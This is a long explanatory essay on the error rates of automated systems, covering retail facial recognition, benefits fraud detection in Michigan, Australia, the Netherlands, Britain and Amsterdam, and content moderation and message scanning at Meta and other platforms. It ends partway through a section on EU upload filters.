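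The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores until 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

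According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its false positives, and it had filled the watchlist with poor-quality images. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single image, in more than 130 stores across the country. Nobody could have visited all of those stores in that time, so even a basic review of the alerts would have revealed the problem. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely at stores in mostly Black or Asian areas.

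Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the system as a pilot that it had already ended, but it agreed to a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. The order also required Rite Aid to test any other automated biometric security system for accuracy, tell people when it added them to a database, investigate complaints and stop using any system whose risks it could not control. The FTC set no maximum error rate. It alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, which is similar to a negligence claim, and it brought the case more than three years after the system had stopped running.

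New Zealand's privacy regulator got involved much earlier. In 2024 the grocery company Foodstuffs North Island tested live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets, to identify people whom stores had recorded behaving violently or causing other serious harm. The Privacy Commissioner monitored the trial and examined the match threshold and the rules on watchlists, deletion and staff checks. Two trained employees had to agree on a match before anyone acted on it. Even so, staff at a Rotorua supermarket mistook a Māori woman for someone on the watchlist and told her to leave.

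The Commissioner concluded in 2025 that the trial had complied with privacy law. An evaluation estimated that the trial had reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, and the Commissioner considered its safeguards adequate but warned that more work was needed before wider use, particularly on accuracy for Māori and Pacific people. The cameras made about 226 million scans, including repeat visits, and produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 as matches. The other 534, some of which may have been correct, made up 0.0002% of scans, slightly below the Met's false alert rate. However, they made up 31% of alerts, while false alerts were 0.48% of the Met's alerts. If staff had acted on every alert without checking it, they might have confronted the wrong shopper up to about three times in ten.

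## Fraud detection: error rates that nobody measured or chose

The New Zealand supermarkets knew how many alerts their staff had rejected, because two employees checked each match before anyone approached the shopper. Benefits agencies have often stopped a payment or demanded money first, and left the claimant to prove them wrong.

The process usually starts when a computer compares claimants' records with other data, such as tax returns, and flags people whose details don't match. The agency suspends their payments or sends them a bill, and asks for evidence. People who reply in time with convincing documents get their money back. The agency records everyone else as overpaid or fraudulent, including those who never received the letter or no longer have their old payslips.

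Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people, 600 of whom have done nothing wrong. If only 200 of the 600 clear their names, the agency will record 20% of its flags as mistakes, when 60% were. Making people fill out a longer form to clear their names would lower the recorded error rate further, because fewer innocent people would complete it. An agency can run a system like this for years without choosing an error rate or finding out what it is.

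### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, in 2013. The state wanted it to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review from the claims process, according to Bridge Michigan (2021).

MiDAS followed programmed rules and did not learn from past cases. Claimants who sued over it in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* described how it worked. It looked for differences between what claimants and their employers had reported, then sent claimants multiple-choice questions, often through an online account they had stopped using. MiDAS automatically treated anyone who didn't answer within ten days as a fraud case. It also spread earnings evenly across a three-month period, so someone who had worked for six weeks and then lost the job could appear to be hiding wages.

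State law added penalties of 400%. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes Colvin, who had claimed benefits after a cleaning company let her go. She was eligible, but the agency told her she owed more than $13,000.

The system produced 53,633 fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the agency later rechecked 22,427 of them with the US Department of Labor and found that 20,965 were not fraud. The widely quoted 93% error rate comes from this review. A news report in the AI Incident Database explains that the rate covers cases the computer decided alone.

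The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to about 28,000 other cases from the same period. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed by May 2017. If the unreviewed cases were wrong equally often, about 34,000 of some 50,000 findings were mistakes, or 68%. The University of Michigan's public policy school, the Ford School (2024), gives a higher figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused. So 93% is too high for MiDAS as a whole, but even the lower estimate means that most of the people it accused were innocent.

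Appeals might have exposed this sooner. The state auditor found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This figure alone proves little, since innocent people are probably more likely to appeal. But the auditor also found that the agency had not notified people properly, so many could not appeal in time. Their cases remained recorded as fraud until somebody reopened them.

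### Robodebt's averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, didn't use machine learning either. The welfare agency took the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what claimants had declared.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. If she couldn't explain the gap, perhaps because a former employer had closed, the agency used the average to calculate a debt. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, notes that students were especially at risk because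 the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Ministers approved the scheme as a savings measure without a clear account of the averaging method. Officials had warned in early 2015 that averaging might need a change in the law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not disclose this, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. The Royal Commission into the scheme found the proposal misleading.

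The agency also had warnings from individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. But these decisions were not published, so the agency could lose one case and continue with all the others.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, the 2021 judgment approving a settlement with the victims, puts the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). Some of these people may have been overpaid, but nobody knows how many, because the government cancelled all the debts that relied on averaging and did not recalculate them. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*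 (2023) quotes the Commission's conclusion that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong, with nationality as one of the inputs. The model learned from experience without meaningful human oversight and flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The authority suspended the benefits of parents it selected, and the civil servants who reviewed their files did not know why the model had given them a high score.

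The model caused only part of the harm. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and treated their customers as suspects. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who couldn't account for a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Even with an unbiased model, a parent with a missing receipt could have faced that penalty. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later.

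A machine learning model has a threshold that an official can point to, whereas Robodebt had only a formula and MiDAS a set of rules. This difference matters less in practice than it seems, because the ten-day deadline in Michigan, the averaging in Australia and the all-or-nothing repayments in the Netherlands each helped determine how many honest people the agency would punish, and how badly. Somebody chose each of these, apparently without estimating how many honest people would be punished.

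### Child benefit and travel records

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. It may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can easily keep paying parents who have moved abroad. In 2024 it began comparing claims with airline passenger records held by the Home Office. If someone seemed to have left the country for 12 weeks or more, HMRC stopped the payments and asked for proof of residence.

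According to the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, experienced staff in the 2024 pilot looked for signs that the parent still had a job in Britain and removed those cases before stopping any payments (*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, 2026). In the 2025 rollout, HMRC stopped payments first and then ran a simpler version of that check.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
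|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527 | 5,327 |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Not yet decided by April 2026 | 0 | 628 |
| Payments stopped | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Payments wrongly stopped | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |

HMRC moved the check because experienced staff were not available in time and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. Staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025. Nobody had overall responsibility for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk or considered how much of it HMRC was willing to accept. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not include what HMRC did afterwards.

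The records were poor evidence that anyone had emigrated. They listed people who had booked a flight but not taken it, including a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin looked as though they had never returned. HMRC also matched five years of travel instead of the one it had planned, and noticed only after the rollout began. As a result, it stopped payments for some children born after the trip in question.

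Most of the parents probably received a 14-page form with 73 questions, because HMRC sent it to everyone whose records showed travel to the European Economic Area. In The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, a father describes losing his payments because of a five-day family holiday in Vienna two years earlier.

HMRC had estimated that eligible people caught up in the checks would make up less than 1% of recipients. That estimate was correct, because the 14,156 eligible parents were about 0.2% of the families receiving child benefit, but they were 59% of those whose payments HMRC stopped.

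Even the 59% depends on how hard it was to prove eligibility. In the pilot, HMRC ended the payments of anyone who didn't respond, so the people it counted as ineligible presumably include some eligible parents. During the rollout, after complaints, it let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. HMRC thinks this explains why only 38% of the matches it investigated turned out to be ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. Some ineligible parents may well have passed the telephone check.

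### Scoring requests for an advance

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, has measured more of its errors. People who apply for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. Since 2022 a machine learning model has scored these requests, and DWP holds back any that score above a threshold until a caseworker has reviewed them. The caseworkers also receive some low-risk requests and can't see the scores, which helps stop them assuming that every request is suspicious.

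DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model flagged various groups with how often those flags were right.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times as often | 0.97 times as often |
| Ages 55 to 65 | Ages 35 to 44 | 2.80 times as often | 0.58 times as often |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times as often | 0.24 times as often |

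The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and its flags on them were no more likely to be correct, so their risk of a false flag was also more than twice as high. DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, but judged it reasonable to keep using the model in the meantime.

DWP counted the result for couples as good because both of their figures were below 1. That is a weak test, because the model flagged couples almost as often as single people but was right about them only a quarter as often.

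The assessment covers only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered DWP's optional equality questions. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis had also found disparities by disability and marital status.

DWP also doesn't report what share of flagged requests were legitimate. It says the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as a random sample would, but the department's top civil servant told MPs that it has no random checking programme to measure exactly how many requests are fraudulent (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). DWP believes that it lost between £0 and £60 million of the £800 million it advanced in 2024–25 to fraud and error, which is at most 7.5%. If a similar share of requests is fraudulent, a rough estimate is that no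 more than 22% of flagged requests (2.9 × 7.5%) would be fraudulent and at least 78% would be legitimate.

DWP counts a flag as correct when the caseworker refuses the advance. The flag would therefore count as correct both for a fraudster who gives up and for an honest applicant who can't find a document in time.

In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, announced in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it would take no further action on the model. DWP had shown it classified information, including evidence that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Leaving nationality out doesn't rule out bias, since other details on a form can reveal that somebody is foreign. The IMA concluded that EU citizens protected by the Brexit agreements faced no increased risk of disadvantage. That is hard to reconcile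 with DWP's own figure of 2.27, unless retraining has since closed the gap.

### Searching bank accounts

DWP is also gaining a much broader source of flags. Under a 2025 law, it can require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify. The Child Poverty Action Group explains that DWP could start using this power once it had published the rules in its *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026). Breaching the code does not in itself make anyone liable, but a court may take the breach into account.

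Particle News' *DWP publishes code setting rules for bank checks on benefits* gives savings above £16,000 as an example of what banks will look for. Banks may tell DWP who holds the account and why it matched, but may not pass on a list of transactions. A match leads only to further checks, and DWP will begin with a few banks.

The £16,000 limit will produce false positives because Universal Credit ignores some savings, such as certain compensation payments, and a balance doesn't show where the money came from. The limited start lets DWP count these mistakes before it expands the scheme. Publishing the count would help, because outsiders know little about how the British government looks for fraud. By February 2026, departments had published 125 records of the algorithms they use, and only 11 mentioned fraud, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle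 fraud 'underdeveloped', say MPs*.

### A city that measured and stopped

Amsterdam wanted to avoid another benefits scandal, so it built Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications for closer review. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more problems among them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs what happened, using results the city supplied.

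The model scored each application on 15 pieces of information, not including gender, race or nationality, and sent those scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. The city first tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications so the city could count the model's mistakes, with no consequences for the applicants. The figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the test data show why the city had to choose a definition of fairness.

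| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, yet a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants was wrong. This can happen because caseworkers had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model can't have equal error rates on every measure. The gap between the two percentages may itself reflect prejudice, since it comes from the caseworkers' past judgements, which the model learned from.

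Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It weighted past cases in training according to nationality. This almost eliminated the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities but widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

The city then used the corrected model on real applications from June to August 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, but the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

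Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold and tried again, but that might not have removed the new biases. The city had defined success beforehand, the model had not met that definition, and only three months of applicants had been exposed to the model.

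### Between the flag and the check

Agencies have good reason to look for fraud. DWP overpaid about £9.9 billion in 2025–26, including £6.8 billion lost to fraud, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Claimants also suffer when an honest mistake goes unnoticed and grows into a large debt. HMRC and DWP point out that if they didn't flag a few people, they would have to make everyone prove their eligibility, which would burden far more honest families. They add that a flag only prompts a check and staff make the final decision.

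How good that defence is depends on what happens to a person before the check.

| System | How it flagged people | What could happen before a proper check |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Programmed rules | A fraud finding and penalties |
| Robodebt | Data matching and averaging | A debt |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine learning and officials' suspicions | Suspended benefits |
| Child benefit, 2025 | Data matching | Suspended payments |
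| Child benefit, 2026 | Data matching | A letter and a month to reply |
| Universal Credit advances | Machine learning | A delay, typically of one day |
| Amsterdam's pilot | Machine learning | None reported |

The defence works fairly well for Universal Credit advances. The median delay was one day, which is much less harmful than losing weeks of income, although some people waited longer and the figure leaves out anyone whose advance DWP refused. The defence doesn't work for child benefit in 2025. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not a computer, had decided to stop each payment, but a person who approves a suspension without looking for evidence of a job has checked very little.

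Stopping payments immediately also saved HMRC very little. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so waiting a month for a reply costs about £195 if the family is ineligible. At that rate, waiting would have cost around £1.8 million for all 9,010 ineligible claimants in the rollout, or 3% of the £60 million HMRC expects to save, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money. Parents who replied in time would have kept receiving payments while HMRC checked. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave people a month to reply and first checked whether they had a job.

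Savings targets help explain why agencies overlook such trade-offs. HMRC had assumed it would save £128 million in the first year by finding 20,475 ineligible claims. It tracked the losses it prevented, but had no direct measure of how it treated claimants. DWP aims to reduce overpayments to 2.8% of spending by 2028–29, and wrongly suspending someone's benefit doesn't count against that target. DWP also expects reviews of existing Universal Credit claims to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). In 2024–25 it reviewed 924,000 claims and found errors in 20%, below the 24% it had expected. Roughly 740,000 reviews therefore found nothing wrong. Claimants under review risked suspension if they missed the two-week deadline for sending evidence.

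### What redress can repair

Most agencies have eventually returned money. Michigan announced more than $20.8 million in refunds (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It later agreed to a $20 million settlement, which victims waited nearly nine years to receive. Australia refunded the Robodebt payments and in September 2025 agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. The Netherlands offered each recognised victim at least €30,000.

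A refund comes too late for someone who has already lost a home. Amnesty International describes Dutch families who were evicted because they couldn't pay the rent, and others who divorced under the strain. The Robodebt inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

Compensation also tends to reach only people who ask for it. By April 2026 HMRC had compensated 51 parents, fewer than one in 250 of those whose payments it had wrongly stopped. It paid them £3,200 in total, an average of £63 each. HMRC mentioned the low total to the auditors as a sign that claimants had not fared too badly. But parents had to show financial loss or distress to get anything, and many may not have thought £63 was worth filling in another form.

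HMRC did better when it acted without waiting for claims. In late October 2025 it began running the employment check on every open case, and by mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments. Those parents didn't have to prove anything because HMRC already held the evidence.

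## Content moderation: errors that harm different people

Content moderation, the work of deciding which posts and accounts to remove, can hurt someone whichever way it goes wrong. A false positive silences a user or cuts a small business off from its customers. A false negative leaves up a threat, a scam, or an intimate photograph posted by a vengeful ex, and the woman in the photograph may never have used the platform. Taxpayers share the loss when a benefits agency misses a fraud, but the harm from a missed death threat falls on the person it names. Raising the threshold for removal protects users and businesses from wrongful removal, but it also leaves more threats, scams, and intimate photographs up.

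### Removing a post, checking it or leaving it up

Platforms often use more than one threshold. A model estimates how likely each post is to break a rule. The platform removes posts with very high scores automatically, sends less certain ones to human reviewers, and leaves the rest up unless somebody reports them. If platforms set thresholds by weighing the harm from each kind of error, the thresholds should be lower for rules where a missed case does more harm, such as those against child abuse.

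Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day and sorts them like this.

| Model's confidence | Posts a day | Break the rules | Don't break the rules | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 200,000 | 194,000 | 6,000 | Automatic removal |
| 60% to 95% | 300,000 | 225,000 | 75,000 | Human review |
| Below 60% | 99.5 million | 99,500 | 99.4 million | No action |

Only 3% of the automatic removals are mistakes, but that is 6,000 a day, or about 2.2 million a year. Reviewing the middle row is expensive, because if each reviewer can judge 500 posts a day, the platform needs 600 reviewers at work every day. If the platform dismissed the reviewers and removed every post in that row, it would wrongly remove 81,000 posts a day, or 16% of all its removals. If it left those posts up instead, another 225,000 posts that break the rules would stay online each day.

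### Choosing which mistakes to make

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, argued in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that platforms moderate too many posts to get every decision right, so they have to choose which errors they prefer. On this view, people should judge a platform mainly by the mix of errors its rules and software produce, and by whether it can justify that mix in public, rather than by whether it should have removed a particular post.

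YouTube made such a choice in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home. It relied more on software and, for subjects such as child safety and violent extremism, accepted more wrongful removals to miss less harmful content. It took down about 11 million videos between April and June, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. It reversed about half of the removals that people appealed, compared with about a quarter before.

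Someone whose account a platform wrongly closes can accept that the platform made the right trade-off on average and still have a complaint, because she has lost her photographs and her customers. Contractualists would add that other people's slightly more pleasant feeds can't outweigh her loss. She can reasonably demand an explanation, a chance to reply, and a correction if she is right.

In a later article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek replied that individual appeals are a poor way to fix a system because they deal only with cases that somebody brings, after the harm has happened. That is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but the person may still be owed something, and how much should depend on the penalty. A platform can reasonably cite its average performance to defend hiding a joke for a day, but it should have a person look at the evidence before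 it closes someone's account for child abuse.

### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has publicly changed which of the two errors it prefers. In December 2024 its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that "our error rates are too high", according to Northeastern University's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly*. Meta was removing millions of posts a day at the time, and it estimated that one to two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks.

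In January 2025 Meta decided to require more confidence before removing posts. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, sometimes required several layers of review, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes. Meta kept searching for illegal and very serious material, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For less serious violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting. Users can only report posts they have seen, which doesn't help people who have no account and don't know that others are abusing them.

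Meta also changed its rules, dropping restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* reproduces a statement in which Joel Kaplan, Meta's new head of public policy, explained the change. The digital rights group EFF objected that Meta had loosened its rules selectively, in particular by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. When a platform permits an insult it used to ban, leaving the insult up no longer counts as an error, so the platform's record improves even though the person insulted is no better off.

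Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the decision himself in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), presenting it as a return to free expression after years of pressure from governments and the media to censor more. He acknowledged that Meta would now catch less harmful material. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* notes that Zuckerberg, not the moderators, had also set the old policies, and reads the announcement as a message to "an audience of one", incoming president Donald Trump.

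There is little sign that Meta consulted the people whom the missed posts would harm. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, complained in April 2025 that the company had announced the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. It also said Meta had published nothing about any prior human rights assessment. Even FIRE, a free-speech group that welcomed the changes and had proposed similar principles, said it didn't know whether it had influenced them.

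### Mistakes and abuse after the change

Meta measures missed content by prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break a rule. A prevalence of 0.07% means that 7 in every 10,000 views are of such posts. The table combines this measure with what Meta has reported about wrongful removals.

| Period | Wrongful removals | Bullying on Facebook | Violent and graphic content on Facebook |
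|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% |
| January to March 2025 | Down by half in the US | 0.07–0.08% | About 0.09% |
| July to September 2025 | Under 10% of Facebook removals | Higher | 0.19–0.20% |
| October to December 2025 | Little changed, apart from a bug | Little changed | 0.15–0.16% |
| April to June 2026 | About 9% of Facebook removals | Little changed | 0.20–0.21% |

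By August 2025 Meta said it had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. That figure describes the number of mistakes, which can fall simply because a company removes less. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If the share of wrongful removals had stayed the same, mistakes in that category would have dropped by 54% without any improvement in accuracy. Social Media Today similarly argued that lower enforcement inevitably produces fewer mistakes but lets more harmful posts through.

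Accuracy also seems to have improved, though by much less than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) was the first to include the company's global precision, the share of removals that were correct. It was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures for mid-2026 of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, modestly higher than the earlier estimate of 80% to 90%.

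Meta says that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. That is accurate, but the number of people affected is still large. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million wrongly flagged items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day across both.

Violent content was about three times as prevalent on Facebook in mid-2026 as in late 2024. Higher thresholds explain some of this increase, but probably not all of it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase to changes made to reduce mistakes. Meta says the increase in the third quarter of 2025 came largely from new training and procedures for the people who label its samples, and it attributes the 2026 increase to world events. The latest figures also may not be comparable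 with the older ones, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company was about to start using AI to help measure prevalence.

The prevalence of bullying rose much less, by about one view in 10,000 in early 2025, an increase Meta attributed to a surge of abusive posts in March. That is still 100,000 more views of bullying for every billion views on the site. Prevalence is also a poor measure of how much victims suffer. A humiliating video of a girl, watched by 200 of her classmates, adds only 200 views to a total in the billions.

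People outside Meta can't work out how many more abusive posts stayed up for each wrongful removal that the new thresholds prevented, because Meta reports wrongful removals as a share of posts and missed abuse as a share of views. They can calculate the equivalent ratio for the benefits agency in the opening example.

Better software can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta's precision did not get worse. Meta attributes the drop to large language models. In early tests, its newer systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams did and cut error rates by more than 60%, according to daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*.

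### Accounts banned for alleged child exploitation

In mid-2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and permanently closed their accounts. The BBC spoke to several of them, including a man from Aberdeen who lost more than ten years of messages and photographs. Meta restored his account shortly after the BBC contacted its press office. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition about wrongful bans. Meta admitted a technical fault that affected Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

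Meta imposed these bans in the same months that it reported far fewer mistakes. One likely reason is that it kept searching aggressively for serious violations, including child exploitation. That choice is defensible, since missing an abuser can be catastrophic for a child, but it concentrates the remaining errors where a false accusation does the most damage. The published precision figures cover removed content, so they don't measure how many account bans were wrong. In those figures, a deleted holiday photograph also counts the same as a deleted post that led Meta to accuse its author of abusing children.

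Checking each case before closing an account would cost a large company fairly little. If a platform planned to ban 10,000 people a day for child exploitation and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, it would need about 100 reviewers working eight-hour days. Human review wouldn't catch every mistake. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor, and Google closed his account and reported him, even though its process included human review. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account, The New York Times reported. An appeal that let him show the doctor's message might have worked better.

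Meta says people will continue to oversee appeals against account closures. For the first time, the Oversight Board is also reviewing the company's approach to disabling accounts. The Board had previously concentrated on individual posts.

### Scanning private messages

This trade-off is hardest for private messages. Some providers scan them for images of child sexual abuse and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. A false negative may leave a child with an abuser, while a false positive may lead a stranger to read an innocent person's intimate messages and the police to investigate them.

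Error rates vary widely with what the software looks for. To find known images, it compares each file's digital fingerprint with fingerprints of images that investigators have already confirmed. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) cites a false positive rate as low as 1 in 50 billion for some of these tools. To find new images or grooming, the software uses a model to estimate the probability that content is abusive, and the provider chooses the threshold for flagging it. The Commission's figures for 2024 include both kinds of tool.

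| Provider | Error rate | How the provider calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | Matches to known images that human reviewers rejected (10 of 1,834) |
| Meta | 0.12% | Items restored after appeals (1,800 of 1.5 million) |
| Yubo, a social app | 13% | Automatic flags for grooming on which moderators took no action |

Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate. LinkedIn reported 0% by dividing zero by zero. None of the providers gave separate rates for each technology, although the law required them to.

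Child abuse material is such a small share of what companies scan that the choice of technology matters a great deal. In 2024 Microsoft scanned about 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified some 26,000 as child abuse material. At that volume, a system with a false positive rate of 1 in 50 billion would probably flag no innocent items in a year. A model that wrongly flagged 1 in every 1,000 innocent items would flag about 9.6 million, or roughly 370 for each of the 26,000. Reviewers could reject most of these, but they would have to look at millions of private pictures to do it.

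A correct match also doesn't always lead police to a crime. Germany received 205,728 reports in 2024 from the American clearing house that collects them, and its federal police judged nearly half irrelevant under German criminal law. The software was not necessarily wrong, since some of those reports may have described material that is illegal elsewhere, but the police still received people's private data.

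The Commission concluded that the available data were insufficient to say definitively whether scanning was proportionate, but that nothing indicated it wasn't. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, objects that lawmakers shouldn't make an exception to fundamental rights permanent on such thin evidence. He is right that missing data can't establish proportionality. But the Commission also reports that governments identified thousands of children in the period it covered, though many countries could not tell which of them scanning had helped to find. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* describes the "grave concerns" of Europol's director about losing the reports that scanning produces.

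EU privacy law normally forbids providers from scanning private messages, and since 2021 scanning has depended on a temporary exemption. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption lapsed on 3 April, but Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would continue to scan, as The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026) reports. In July the EU restored the exemption until April 2028. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* explains that the exemption no longer covers end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

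Negotiators are still arguing over permanent rules. At least nine governments want to let providers look for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Parliament wants searches limited to known images and particular suspects, with prior approval. This would rule out the tools with the highest error rates, but also the ones that might find a child whose abuse nobody has discovered.

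The two sides had not settled the main points when member states' ambassadors met on 2 December 2026, and the next round of talks is due on 8 December. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German bar association fears that this would let providers scan messages on people's phones before encrypting them. According to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

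### A court's limit on upload filters

In copyright law, European judges have come close to saying which error is worse. A 2019 EU directive makes large video and social media platforms liable for users' infringing uploads unless, among other things, they do their best to keep out works that rights holders have identified. In practice, a site the size of YouTube can only do this with software that checks uploads before they appear. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the rule, arguing that it threatened free expression.

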